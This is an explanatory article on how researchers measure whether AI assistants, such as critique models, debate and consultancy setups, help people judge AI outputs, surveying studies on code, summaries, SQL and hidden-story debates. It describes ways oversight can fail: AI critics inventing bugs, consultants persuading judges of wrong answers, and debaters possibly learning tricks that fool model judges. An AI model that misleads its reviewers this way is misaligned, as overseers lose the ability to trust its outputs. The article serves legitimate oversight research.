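# Measuring whether AI assistance helps people check AI outputs

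## What it means for AI assistance to help a reviewer

In AI-assisted review, a person judges an AI system's work with the help of notes from a second AI system. AI companies use people's verdicts to train and evaluate language models, and the verdicts get harder to reach as the outputs get longer and more technical. Most of the difficulty in testing these review systems is that good notes don't necessarily make people right more often than they would be without them.

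*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from Google DeepMind. A crowdworker has to rate whether a sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's chatbot, is accurate. A box above the sentence contains AI-written notes. For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, the notes list two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a good share of what a person needs in a day. They cite web pages that give 40 mg as an adult's daily need and 58.8 mg as the content of 100 g of raw fruit. They mark both claims accurate and give an overall verdict of "accurate" at 95% confidence. The box also includes a warning that all of this could be misleading. The crowdworker can read the whole box, read only the verdict, or ignore the box and search the web.

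AI assistance works in much the same way when the reviewer is checking a program. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows a short Python function that ChatGPT wrote to open files only if they are inside one permitted directory. The function checks whether the file's path starts with the directory's name. An AI critic wrote that a user could get around this check with a similarly named directory. The criticism is correct, but the reviewer has to work that out.

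The *reviewer* is the person who decides, and the *assistant* is the system that writes the notes. *Uplift* is the reviewer's accuracy with the assistant minus their accuracy without it, on comparable items. Jain and colleagues looked at 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low. Crowdworkers on their own got 67.3% right. Those who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, got 73.3% right, an uplift of 6 percentage points.

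A reviewer can also accept whatever the AI says without checking it, which is *deference*. Someone who always defers is exactly as accurate as the assistant alone, a level called the *AI-alone baseline*. Over the full set of 1,918 sentences, the DeepMind assistant was right 87.7% of the time and unaided individuals 75.1%, so anyone who copied every verdict would have shown an uplift of 12.6 points. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and copying its verdicts would have made reviewers about 7 points less accurate than unaided individuals. A positive uplift therefore does not establish that anyone checked anything, and its size depends heavily on which items the researchers picked.

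*Over-reliance* means doing worse than unaided on the items where the assistant is wrong. Crowdworkers who saw the DeepMind assistant's full notes, verdict included, did exactly that. *Under-reliance* means failing to gain on the items where the assistant is right. (Jain and colleagues set a harsher standard here: they count every wrong rating on an item that the assistant got right, so by their measure some under-reliance turned up with every form of assistance.)

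The comparison with unaided work matters because the items an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Unaided crowdworkers scored 71.3% on the low-confidence sentences that the DeepMind assistant got right and 61.5% on the ones it got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why leaving out the comparison would mislead. On 122 items where the AI's confidence was low, people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Yet with the more effective of the two kinds of assistance, their accuracy on the items the AI got wrong was 5.3 points higher than without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Presumably many of these people would have been wrong anyway.

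### Three results that go by the name of helpfulness

Researchers report at least three findings as evidence that an assistant helps: it finds errors, reviewers like it, or reviewers make better decisions with it. Of these, only better decisions by reviewers count as uplift.

Some of the most impressive results for AI assistance are in finding errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. Workers asked to list flaws listed about 50% more when they could see the model's suggestions, and most of the flaws on the assisted lists came directly from the model. But a longer list doesn't show whether the person then accepts the good summaries and rejects the bad ones.

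The work on programs has the same gap. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, on two sets of programs, all of which had a known bug. It caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did. They also counted the bugs that CriticGPT invented, and they warn that these could lead people into mistakes. But because neither set included sound programs, a reviewer could not have thrown out good code over an invented bug, and one who rejected every program would have been right every time.

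It is easier to measure whether people like AI assistance than whether it helps them, because a questionnaire is enough. Contractors in the CriticGPT study preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and the researchers kept this figure separate from the number of bugs caught. The AAAI-26 conference tested AI-written reviews of submitted papers, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on six of nine quality criteria. Of the committee members who answered, 49.4% also agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught. Neither survey result measures whether the conference accepted better papers.

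People can prefer the kind of explanation that is worse at helping them catch an AI's mistakes, so a designer who relies on a questionnaire may choose the wrong one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had identified. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw the photographs of similar meals.

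*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is a clear example of measuring better decisions directly, although the items were court cases, not AI outputs. (A default judgment is a ruling against a party that never answered the lawsuit.) Reviewers checked each case against a list of requirements, and those with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Uplift as defined here excludes time, so time needs to be reported separately. Assistance can also slow reviewers down, as every form of it did for the crowdworkers in the DeepMind study.

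### Oracles, language models and people

Every test of an assistant needs a reviewer, and researchers have used three kinds.

An *oracle reviewer* is a program that has the right answer and so judges every piece of assistance correctly. Saunders and colleagues wrote oracles for toy tasks such as adding six-digit numbers. If the answer given for 505579 + 900050 is 1505629, for example, a valid criticism is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, and a few lines of code can confirm it. Such judgements take almost no work once the answer key exists. But using an oracle assumes a reviewer who recognises every good point and never falls for a bad one, and no real reviewer is that reliable.

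A language model can also stand in for the person. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used four models of differing strength as judges across nine tasks. The study took about 5 million model calls, and the researchers say they left people out because of cost and speed of iteration. Unlike an oracle, a model makes mistakes, and this approach assumes that it makes them where a person would, so that an argument which fools the model would also fool a crowdworker. Kenton and colleagues question this assumption because they suspect that the usual fine-tuning leaves models better at answering a question outright than at judging an argument about it. They suggest human studies for comparison.

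*Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) studies software that expands a peer reviewer's judgements into a full review. The paper reports that large-scale tests with people were impractical, so it uses a simulated reviewer, which is given samples of what real reviewers wrote to try to narrow the gap between it and them.

Using human participants is the more time-consuming option. Contractors in the CriticGPT study took a median of about fifty minutes to review one program. The DeepMind crowdworkers were much quicker, at around 14 sentences an hour, but a comparison of ten conditions still took some 1,850 hours of their time. A study with people also depends on the participants resembling the reviewers who will later use the assistant. They may not, even when both groups come from the same pool. By a later round, the DeepMind crowdworkers had improved with practice,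 and the quotations that had helped them before no longer did.

A distinction from an older field fits this problem well. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, were concerned with explanations of what machine-learning models do, and they sorted evaluations by whether people take part and whether the task is the real one:

- *Functionally grounded* evaluation has no people in it. Some formal measure stands in for the quality of the explanation. This suits a measure that experiments with people have already validated, a method that is still immature, or a case where experiments on people would be unethical.
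- *Human-grounded* evaluation puts people, often laypeople, on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict what the model will output. Researchers get more participants for less money.
- *Application-grounded* evaluation has people do the actual job, such as doctors diagnosing patients. It is the most laborious of the three and gives the strongest evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim want it to include a comparison with explanations that other humans wrote.

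Oracles and language-model reviewers both belong under the first heading, even if the language model behaves much like a person. That heading requires somebody to have already checked the stand-in against people, and this requirement is easy to skip.

Simplified tasks with real people carry a similar risk. In a second experiment with the same meals, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 participants to predict what the AI would decide, a common simplified task in that field. These participants trusted and preferred the photographs, the reverse of what happened when people made the decision themselves. The researchers had expected such a problem because predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore it. Two experiments about meals cannot establish how often such reversals happen, but they are reason enough not to assume that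 results from simplified tasks will transfer to real ones.

### Reviewers who know less than the system

The reviewer in the strawberry case could have settled the matter with a search engine. *Scalable oversight* is the harder problem of supervising AI systems that are better than the supervisor at the task. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also refer to handling a large number of outputs.) Testing any solution is difficult because, if the people in the experiment cannot tell whether an output is right, someone else has to check whether their decisions are correct.

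*Sandwiching* is a way around this problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, building on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from the experts or access to anything they have written. The experts mark the results only at the end.

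Bowman and colleagues use medical advice as an example. A language model's training text includes a great deal of sound medical research, along with debunked research and social-media chatter. They ask whether people without medical training could get only appropriate advice from the model, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. These people would be in the same position as everyone would be with a system that surpassed all human experts, except that here someone can find the mistakes afterwards.

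In the full sandwiching design, the non-experts may retrain the model as well as question it. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by having participants only talk to a fixed model and by using an existing answer key in place of the experts. Sandwiching then means measuring uplift on hard questions with known answers, which they did in a first trial with a chat assistant. Kenton and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with weak language models, so their version has no human participants.

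All of this depends on answers that somebody can vouch for. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as models improve, and suspect that some areas, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them.

Free conversation with a model is the plainest form of help that a non-expert can have. Three more structured forms recur in the research.

A *critique* is a written list of claimed errors in an output. The reviewer reads it alongside the output and decides which claims are correct, as with the note on the Python function.

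In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the reviewer, called the judge, picks one. Each side is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that the judge can recognise flaws they could not have found alone.

In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for a single answer. The judge may question the system, then decides whether to accept the answer. Researchers either assign the answer, which is wrong half the time, or let the system choose it, a variant called open consultancy.

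*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. This situation is closer to the open variant than the assigned one, since nobody tells a working assistant to defend a wrong answer on half the items. Kenton and colleagues describe the assigned variant as simulating a worst case, in which human feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge's accuracy in the assigned variant therefore poorly predicts the same judge's accuracy with an assistant that is usually right.

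## Tests that assume a reviewer who never errs

The cheapest way to test an assistant is to give it outputs whose errors the researchers already know and count how many it finds. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Researchers collect outputs with known errors. They can plant the errors themselves, or use errors that somebody has already found. (Some test sets, such as FindTheFlaws, come with errors that experts have marked.)
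2. The assistant goes through each output and flags whatever looks wrong.
3. A person or a language model compares the flags with the known errors. A flag that points to a known error is a hit.
4. If the set also includes sound outputs, researchers count the flags on those as false alarms.

Known errors make scoring more consistent. Contractors in the CriticGPT study agreed with each other much more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

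The result is a score for the assistant. To draw conclusions about review from it, researchers have to specify what a reviewer would do with the flags. A simple choice is an oracle reviewer, which rejects every flagged output that is faulty and accepts everything else.

### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 outputs, of which 40 are faulty. The assistant flags 32 of the faulty outputs and 15 of the 60 sound ones. Four ways of making the decisions give these results:

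| Who decides | Faulty outputs rejected (of 40) | Sound outputs rejected (of 60) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer without help | 20 | 6 | 74 |
| Oracle reviewer with the assistant | 32 | 0 | 92 |
| Fallible reviewer with the assistant | 26 | 11 | 75 |
| Anyone who rejects whatever is flagged | 32 | 15 | 77 |

The assistant appears to add 18 percentage points with the oracle, but it adds only one with the fallible reviewer, who catches six more flawed outputs and also rejects five more sound ones. This reviewer also does worse than someone who rejects every flagged output without reading it. A study that counted just the catches would show only that the assistant raised the catch rate from 50% to 65%.

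The oracle's score depends on three assumptions about the reviewer.

The first assumption is that the reviewer believes every true flag. Researchers made a similar assumption about debugging tools long before language models. Many of those tools rank the lines of a program by how suspicious they look, and researchers scored them by how high the faulty line ranked. This score measures a benefit only if programmers recognise the fault when they look at the faulty line, an assumption known as "perfect bug understanding". Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave developers two debugging tasks, with and without such a tool, and found initial evidence against this assumption. They argued that understanding a failure usually takes more than looking at one line, since programmers also trace how parts of the program depend on each other and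 rerun it with different inputs.

The second assumption is that the reviewer dismisses every false flag. In the example, the oracle judges 60 sound outputs and 32 faulty ones correctly, and the 15 false alarms don't affect the total. An assistant that flagged all 100 outputs would therefore get a perfect score with an oracle, although its flags would give a real reviewer no information.

The third assumption is that reading takes no time. A reviewer with an hour has less time for their own checking if they read 47 flags, while an oracle has no time limit.

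The oracle's score is a ceiling on what people could achieve only if they add nothing of their own. The assistant missed eight faulty outputs, and the oracle accepts all eight, but a careful person might catch some of them. The score therefore overestimates how well people would do where they misjudge flags, and it can underestimate this where they know something that the assistant doesn't.

### Database queries

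The clearest comparison of an oracle with people comes from software that translates plain-English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. In *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2019) built MISP, a system that lets a person correct the translation program, or parser, while it works. The parser builds a query piece by piece. When the parser is unsure of a piece, MISP asks the person a yes-or-no question, such as whether the system needs to return information about a certain column. If the person says no, the parser tries its next-best option.

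The researchers first tested MISP with an oracle reviewer, a simulated user that used the correct query to answer every question MISP asked. It left after three failed corrections in a row. Three graduate students who knew only rudimentary SQL then worked through 100 randomly chosen questions for each of three parsers. The table shows how often the final query matched the correct one.

| Parser | Parser alone | With the simulated user | With people |
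|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet | 58.0% | 77.0% | 63.3% |
| SQLova | 83.0% | 92.0% | 83.7% |
| SyntaxSQLNet | 18.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% |

People achieved a little under half of the simulated gain with the weakest parser, and less than a tenth of it with the strongest. Yao and colleagues also checked whether the queries returned the correct result. On that measure, SQLova got 89% on its own, 95% with the simulated user and 88% with people, so their statement that MISP improved the parser in every setting isn't quite right. A one-point drop on 100 questions is too small to show harm, but there is no sign of the six-point gain in the simulation.

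Interviews with the students suggested that they often did not understand the question. One question was "name the city for kanjiža", and few people would know that the table lists Kanjiža under "Urban Settlement". The researchers found that in 80% of the cases where a student and the simulated user chose differently, either the question was ambiguous or the supposedly correct query was wrong.

To test this explanation, they repeated the SQLova experiment but first let people see the table's contents and the correct query. The share of correct results rose to 93.7%, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that people could understand MISP's questions and answer them correctly when they knew the answer. It is weaker evidence about what happens in practice, because giving participants this information more or less turned them into the error-free reviewers assumed in the simulation.

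How much this matters depends on who does the checking. A person who asks a database their own question knows what they meant, so Yao and colleagues suggest that participants in future studies write the questions themselves. But a crowdworker who rates an answer to someone else's question has the same disadvantage as the graduate students.

MISP also shows how testing with an oracle can favour an assistant that asks too many questions. In a larger simulation, the researchers had MISP ask about every piece of every query, with up to ten alternatives for each. SQLova returned the correct result 99.1% of the time with this version, compared with 85.3% on its own, but MISP asked about 6.6 questions per query. The more selective version asked fewer than one and reached 93.9%. The students tried only the selective version, so nobody knows how well people would have coped with the version that asked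 about everything.

Simulated users of this kind have been used for training as well as evaluation. *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* (2020) trained parsers on feedback from a similar one. If the simulated user is too reliable, the training data will contain fewer errors than real users' feedback would.

In a later study, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested MISP with people again, along with two other aids. They gave 26 participants faulty queries from more recent parsers and 45 minutes to repair as many as they could. One aid broke the query into steps and explained each in plain English, another drew the query as a graph, and the third was a chatbot based on MISP. Participants repaired 55% of queries without an aid, 56% with the explanations, 60% with the graph and 53% with the chatbot. These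 differences could easily be due to chance.

Some of the problems came from the chatbot itself. Participants complained that its corrections were often wrong and came with no explanation to help them check. One asked it to change a column name in one part of the query and found that it had also changed another part. An oracle that knows the correct query would detect such a change immediately.

The result is less clear than it looks, however, because Ning and colleagues counted a task as unaided when the participant ignored the aid. People used the chatbot on only about 41% of the tasks that offered it, so the unaided group includes many tasks on which people chose to do without help, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Experienced SQL users also skipped the explanations and the graph far more often than novices did. The study also could not show whether the aids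 led people to "repair" queries that were already right, because every query in it was faulty.

### A case where the benefit held up

The results for code are more encouraging. TiCoder, a tool introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), asks people about a program's behaviour so that they don't have to work it out from the code. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether it is right. It then discards every candidate that conflicts with the user's answer.

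For instance, one task is to write a function that recognises two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". A user who answers no removes all the programs that allow a third run, without reading any of them.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder both ways. In the simulation, which covered four language models and two sets of Python problems, a correct reference program answered up to five questions per problem. The share of problems on which the model's top suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average.

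They then recruited 15 programmers, each of whom did three tasks, one without TiCoder and one with each of two versions of it. Each task had five suggested programs, one correct program and four buggy ones written by GPT-3.5. Participants gave the right answer 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with the version in which users say whether a test is right. They also reported much less mental effort and took no longer, even counting the time spent on the tests.

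The gain of 44 points with people is close to the 46 points in the simulation mostly by coincidence. The simulation measured whether the top suggestion was correct, while the study with people measured whether they could find the correct program among five. The researchers also chose tests that would remove at least one buggy program if the participant answered correctly, and they made sure the original set always contained a correct program. The sample was small, with fifteen people doing one task per version. The safest reading is that the benefit remained substantial when people replaced the oracle, but that its size in the simulation didn't predict its size with people.

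That benefit seemed smaller in the second version of TiCoder, where participants had to type in the expected output themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from 40%. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who was asked whether the list 1, 2, 4, 6 should give 0 correctly said yes, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3.

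A mistake like this leaves the user worse off than having no help. TiCoder accepts the answer and deletes every program that gives the correct output, so the user can no longer find the right one. This could not happen in the simulation, because the reference program makes no mistakes. Fakhoury and colleagues call such wrong answers a critical risk and recommend letting users skip a question. They also point out that if the tool had suggested 3, people might not have noticed the error. In another task, though, both suggested tests had the wrong expected output, and everyone asked to judge them said so.

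TiCoder's benefit held up much better than MISP's. The studies differ in too many ways to be sure why, but how well participants understood the task seems important. Fakhoury and colleagues wanted participants to understand exactly what the program was for and encouraged them to ask about the instructions, while the students who used MISP often had to guess what a stranger had meant. Together with the MISP experiment that revealed the correct query, this suggests that an oracle is a less misleading substitute for a human reviewer when reviewers know what a right answer would look like and each question is small enough to settle.

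### Critiques of summaries

Critiques take more work to review than yes-or-no questions, since each claimed error may need its own investigation. Saunders and colleagues checked whether people found real flaws or just more flaws by asking some workers to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that would be hard to spot, and to record the flaw. Other workers then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight critiques from a fine-tuned GPT-3-style model.

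Workers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who had written the summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were valid, and accepted 71% of those from assisted workers and 73% of those from unassisted ones. So the extra criticisms were about as sound as the ones people came up with alone.

The number of invalid criticisms can grow even if their percentage stays steady. Assisted workers made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted workers. With the percentages above, these figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. If a single criticism is enough to reject a summary, some sound summaries will be rejected as a result.

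The critiques seem to have made people harsher. On summaries written by the model, unassisted workers found something to criticise 54% of the time and assisted workers 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with assistance. There was no answer key for these summaries, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

The study also doesn't report how well the critic alone does on the intended flaws, so we can't tell whether the workers improved on the critiques they received or would have done better by copying all of them. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

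Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to have people list flaws because they expected this to be the easiest setting in which to measure an effect. They had first tried having people compare answers, which is closer to what a reviewer has to do, but found that task harder to work with.

### Critiques of code

The CriticGPT study comes closer to a full comparison because it tests the critic alone, the person alone and the two together. It also uses two kinds of bug that differ in an important way.

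Contractors made the *inserted* bugs by editing code from ChatGPT. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The *natural* bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, but only those an earlier reviewer had noticed, so they were easier for people to find and less serious on average. Neither set represents the mistakes a reviewer is most likely to miss in practice, which are natural ones that nobody has spotted.

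McAleese and colleagues think CriticGPT did better than contractors on the inserted bugs mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. To a lesser extent, they attribute the difference to the contractors' unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

On the natural bugs, the researchers also tested contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique. The contractors could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The contractors helped by reducing the number of invented bugs and nitpicks. Contractors alone produced the fewest of both, CriticGPT alone produced many more, and the two together fell in between.

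This is a useful check on the oracle's assumptions. The contractors removed only some of the false flags, while an oracle would have removed them all. They seem to have removed few true ones, since the combined critiques were about as comprehensive as the critic's own. But they added few comments, so there was little sign that they caught problems the critic had missed.

Other contractors, who did not know where the critiques came from, preferred the combined critiques to purely human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone. Adding a person did not improve this measure, though it reduced the number of invented bugs.

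McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how many problems CriticGPT raised. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. A reviewer who never errs would always do best with the longest critique. For human reviewers, more flags must do harm past some point, and the researchers say they do not know where that point is. Finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

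They also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it claimed to find a problem, they asked people to re-examine the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, people said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The difference between 24% and 6% is not a reliable measure of the critiques' benefit, because the first group includes only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. There was also no independent record of which objections were right, so in some of the 24%, people may have deferred to a confident but mistaken critique.

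The most direct test of people's decisions is in the paper's appendix, and its result is much less favourable. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed all the tests and one of which failed. They could not run the code, but they saw a critique of each solution from an early critic model about the size of GPT-4. The critiques did not help significantly.

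McAleese and colleagues attribute this failure to the critic, which could not find the bugs itself. They had generated many solutions to get any that worked on such hard problems, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The failure is therefore little evidence about whether people can use a good critique. It does show that an assistant can do very well on inserted bugs and still be no help with a different set of errors. This may be partly because the researchers trained CriticGPT mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them.

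### Contradictions in research papers

Models have improved a great deal since CriticGPT, but researchers still score assistants in much the same way. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for software that helps with peer review. They used language models to turn 257 papers from leading AI conferences into 1,164 altered versions, each with one planted contradiction. They measured how serious a contradiction was by mapping the paper's claims and evidence and counting the steps between the altered passage and one of the main claims. A language model then judged whether a review pointed out the contradiction.

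Their own system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim, about four times as many as the next-best existing system. Part of the advantage came from the model, since an older system also improved considerably when the researchers switched it to Claude.

These figures carry the oracle's assumptions with them. The system wrote four reviews of each paper, and the researchers counted a success if any one of them mentioned the contradiction. A person would have to read all four and recognise which complaint mattered. The benchmark also has no penalty for complaints that are false. (The researchers did run their judging model on reviews of unaltered papers, but this was to check that it didn't report contradictions that weren't there. It says nothing about how many other faults the reviews invented.)

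The system did worse on real errors than its results on planted ones suggested. Teo and colleagues tested it on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. It raised a problem similar to the stated reason in 26% of cases, and one that matched exactly in 16%. The subject matter probably explains some of the drop, because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and the system was designed for machine learning. Some authors also gave vague reasons for withdrawing, which makes a match harder to establish. But planted contradictions may be easier to find. People who looked at a sample of 50 judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

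The paper does include a study with people, but it measures their opinions of the reviews they received. In 38 sessions, researchers uploaded their own manuscripts and rated the resulting reviews, on average, 4.25 out of 5 for how beneficial they were and 3.70 for how helpful they were. They also marked 378 individual comments as right or wrong. They agreed with 81% of these overall, but with only 68% of those about weaknesses.

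That last number is the closest thing in the study to a rate of false flags, but it is rough because authors have an interest in disagreeing with criticism of their own work and could choose which comments to mark. They also tended to find the more critical reviews slightly less helpful, which is a problem for a tool meant to find errors. Nobody in the study had to decide whether a paper was sound, with or without the system, so the study doesn't measure uplift. A reviewer who used the system might catch most of the serious contradictions, or might overlook them among complaints that fail to convince the author a third of the time.

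## Language models and people as judges of AI debates

An oracle reviewer is no use for testing debate because it already has the correct answer. It would pick the right side whatever the debaters wrote, so even a terrible debate would look like a success. Researchers who want to test debate without people need a simulated reviewer that can be wrong, and they generally use a language model.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Whether this is true depends on the judge as well as the debaters. At least three studies have tested both debate and consultancy with people and language models as judges, so we can compare the two kinds of judge directly.

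### Making a judge who knows less

A model judge may be as capable as the debaters, or even the same model, so researchers have to create the knowledge gap that a human reviewer would have. They do this in one of three ways.

Researchers can *hide a text* from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about old science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. In one story, an Earthman poses as an alien to get a job, and the debaters argue over what the narrator thinks of him. This is the fairest way to compare people and models as judges, because neither has read the story. But the judge lacks only information, whereas an AI that outclasses its reviewers will probably also reason better than they do, and quoting the text can't make up for that difference in reasoning.

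Researchers can use a *less capable model* as the judge. This is closer to the real problem, although a weak model doesn't necessarily have the same weaknesses as a person. It may also have learned the answer in training, so it can ignore the debate. Khan and colleagues tried this too, with GPT-4 as the debaters and Claude 2 as the judge. Debate was no better than having Claude 2 answer alone, and they suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments.

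Researchers can also *tell the model to hold a false belief*, which lets them study a judge that starts out wrong even when the model knows the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation. The results are hard to interpret, because a judge that keeps the false belief might be unpersuaded by the arguments or might just be following the instruction to hold it. Carro and colleagues told their model judges to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that the two instructions may conflict.

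### Debates about a hidden story

In two early studies, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people short debates about reading-comprehension questions, but neither one turn of argument nor two made the judges more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judges could not see. However, the debaters in these experiments were mostly people, and Khan and colleagues note that debate between language models gave no benefit in the 2023 study.

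Khan and colleagues then got a clear benefit from AI debaters. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo each defended one of these answers over three rounds, using at most 150 words per round, and a program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer and had 300 words per round, so that judges got the same amount to read. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each, had GPT-4-Turbo rate them as a judge who hadn't read the story, and kept the one it rated most convincing.

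They recruited 30 people, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well. In the main experiment, these people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The results were as follows:

| | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 60% | 48% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Accuracy with debate | 88% | 76% |
| Uplift from consultancy | 18 points | 6 points |
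| Uplift from debate | 28 points | 28 points |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |

Debate added 28 points for both kinds of judge, but consultancy added 18 for people and only 6 for models. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 22 points with models and 10 with people, so testing on models alone would have overstated its advantage for people.

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both people and models, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two groups started with different error rates. Without help, people were wrong 40% of the time and models 52%, so debate removed 70% of the people's errors and 54% of the models'.

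People judged debates and consultancies on the same 47 questions, but their 60% accuracy without help comes from a later experiment with 24 other questions. If those questions were unusually easy or hard, both uplifts for people are off by the same amount. Debate's lead over consultancy doesn't depend on that figure, so it is the safer number to compare.

Because the set has only 47 questions, the leads of 10 and 22 points might be closer together on other questions. The finding that debate works better than the other method is much more secure. Model judges also did better with debate on a larger set of 400 questions. People did better with debate in every earlier trial that included both methods, and their accuracy when they only read a debate stayed between 86% and 92%, even though the researchers kept changing the prompts and the debaters.

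People judged each debate once, while models judged it twice, with the order of the two answers swapped, because they tended to favour an answer for its position. Some people read consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions, while others asked their own, and the 78% covers both groups. In debates, people were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the transcript. Model judges did worse when a model questioned the debaters, so their results alone would have wrongly suggested that letting reviewers ask questions makes them less accurate.

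Khan and colleagues read every case in which a person chose the wrong answer, and their findings help explain why people benefited more from consultancy than model judges did. In 74% of the errors in consultancies, the person didn't get the consultant to reveal a passage that would have contradicted the consultant's argument. In only 14%, the person went along with a consultant that had no plausible evidence. The model judges seem to have been easier to mislead. They sometimes gave weight to quotations that the program had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. The model judges' accuracy in consultancies also improved with more rounds of questions, which Khan and colleagues think made them less likely to agree with the consultant.

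A model that could read the story got 92.5% of the questions right, more than either kind of judge. This is effectively the AI-alone baseline, and it was 4.5 percentage points better than people with debate. If people could have trusted the model to answer honestly, they would have done better to copy its answer. Debate is for situations where they can't, and the experiment imitates this by always having one debater argue for the wrong answer.

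The researchers also used model judges to study what happens as AI systems become more persuasive, because this took far more judgements than people could make. The judges became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive, because the side with the right answer gained more from the improvement, but they became less accurate as consultants got more persuasive.

People's results partly matched those of the model judges. The researchers had people judge 32 further questions argued by weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and they were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the model judges' results had suggested. But people's results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, even though model judges had rated Claude 2.1 as much more persuasive than GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and language models differ in what persuades them. This difference would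 matter even more if developers trained debaters to persuade a model judge, since the debaters could learn tricks or arguments that work on models but not on people.

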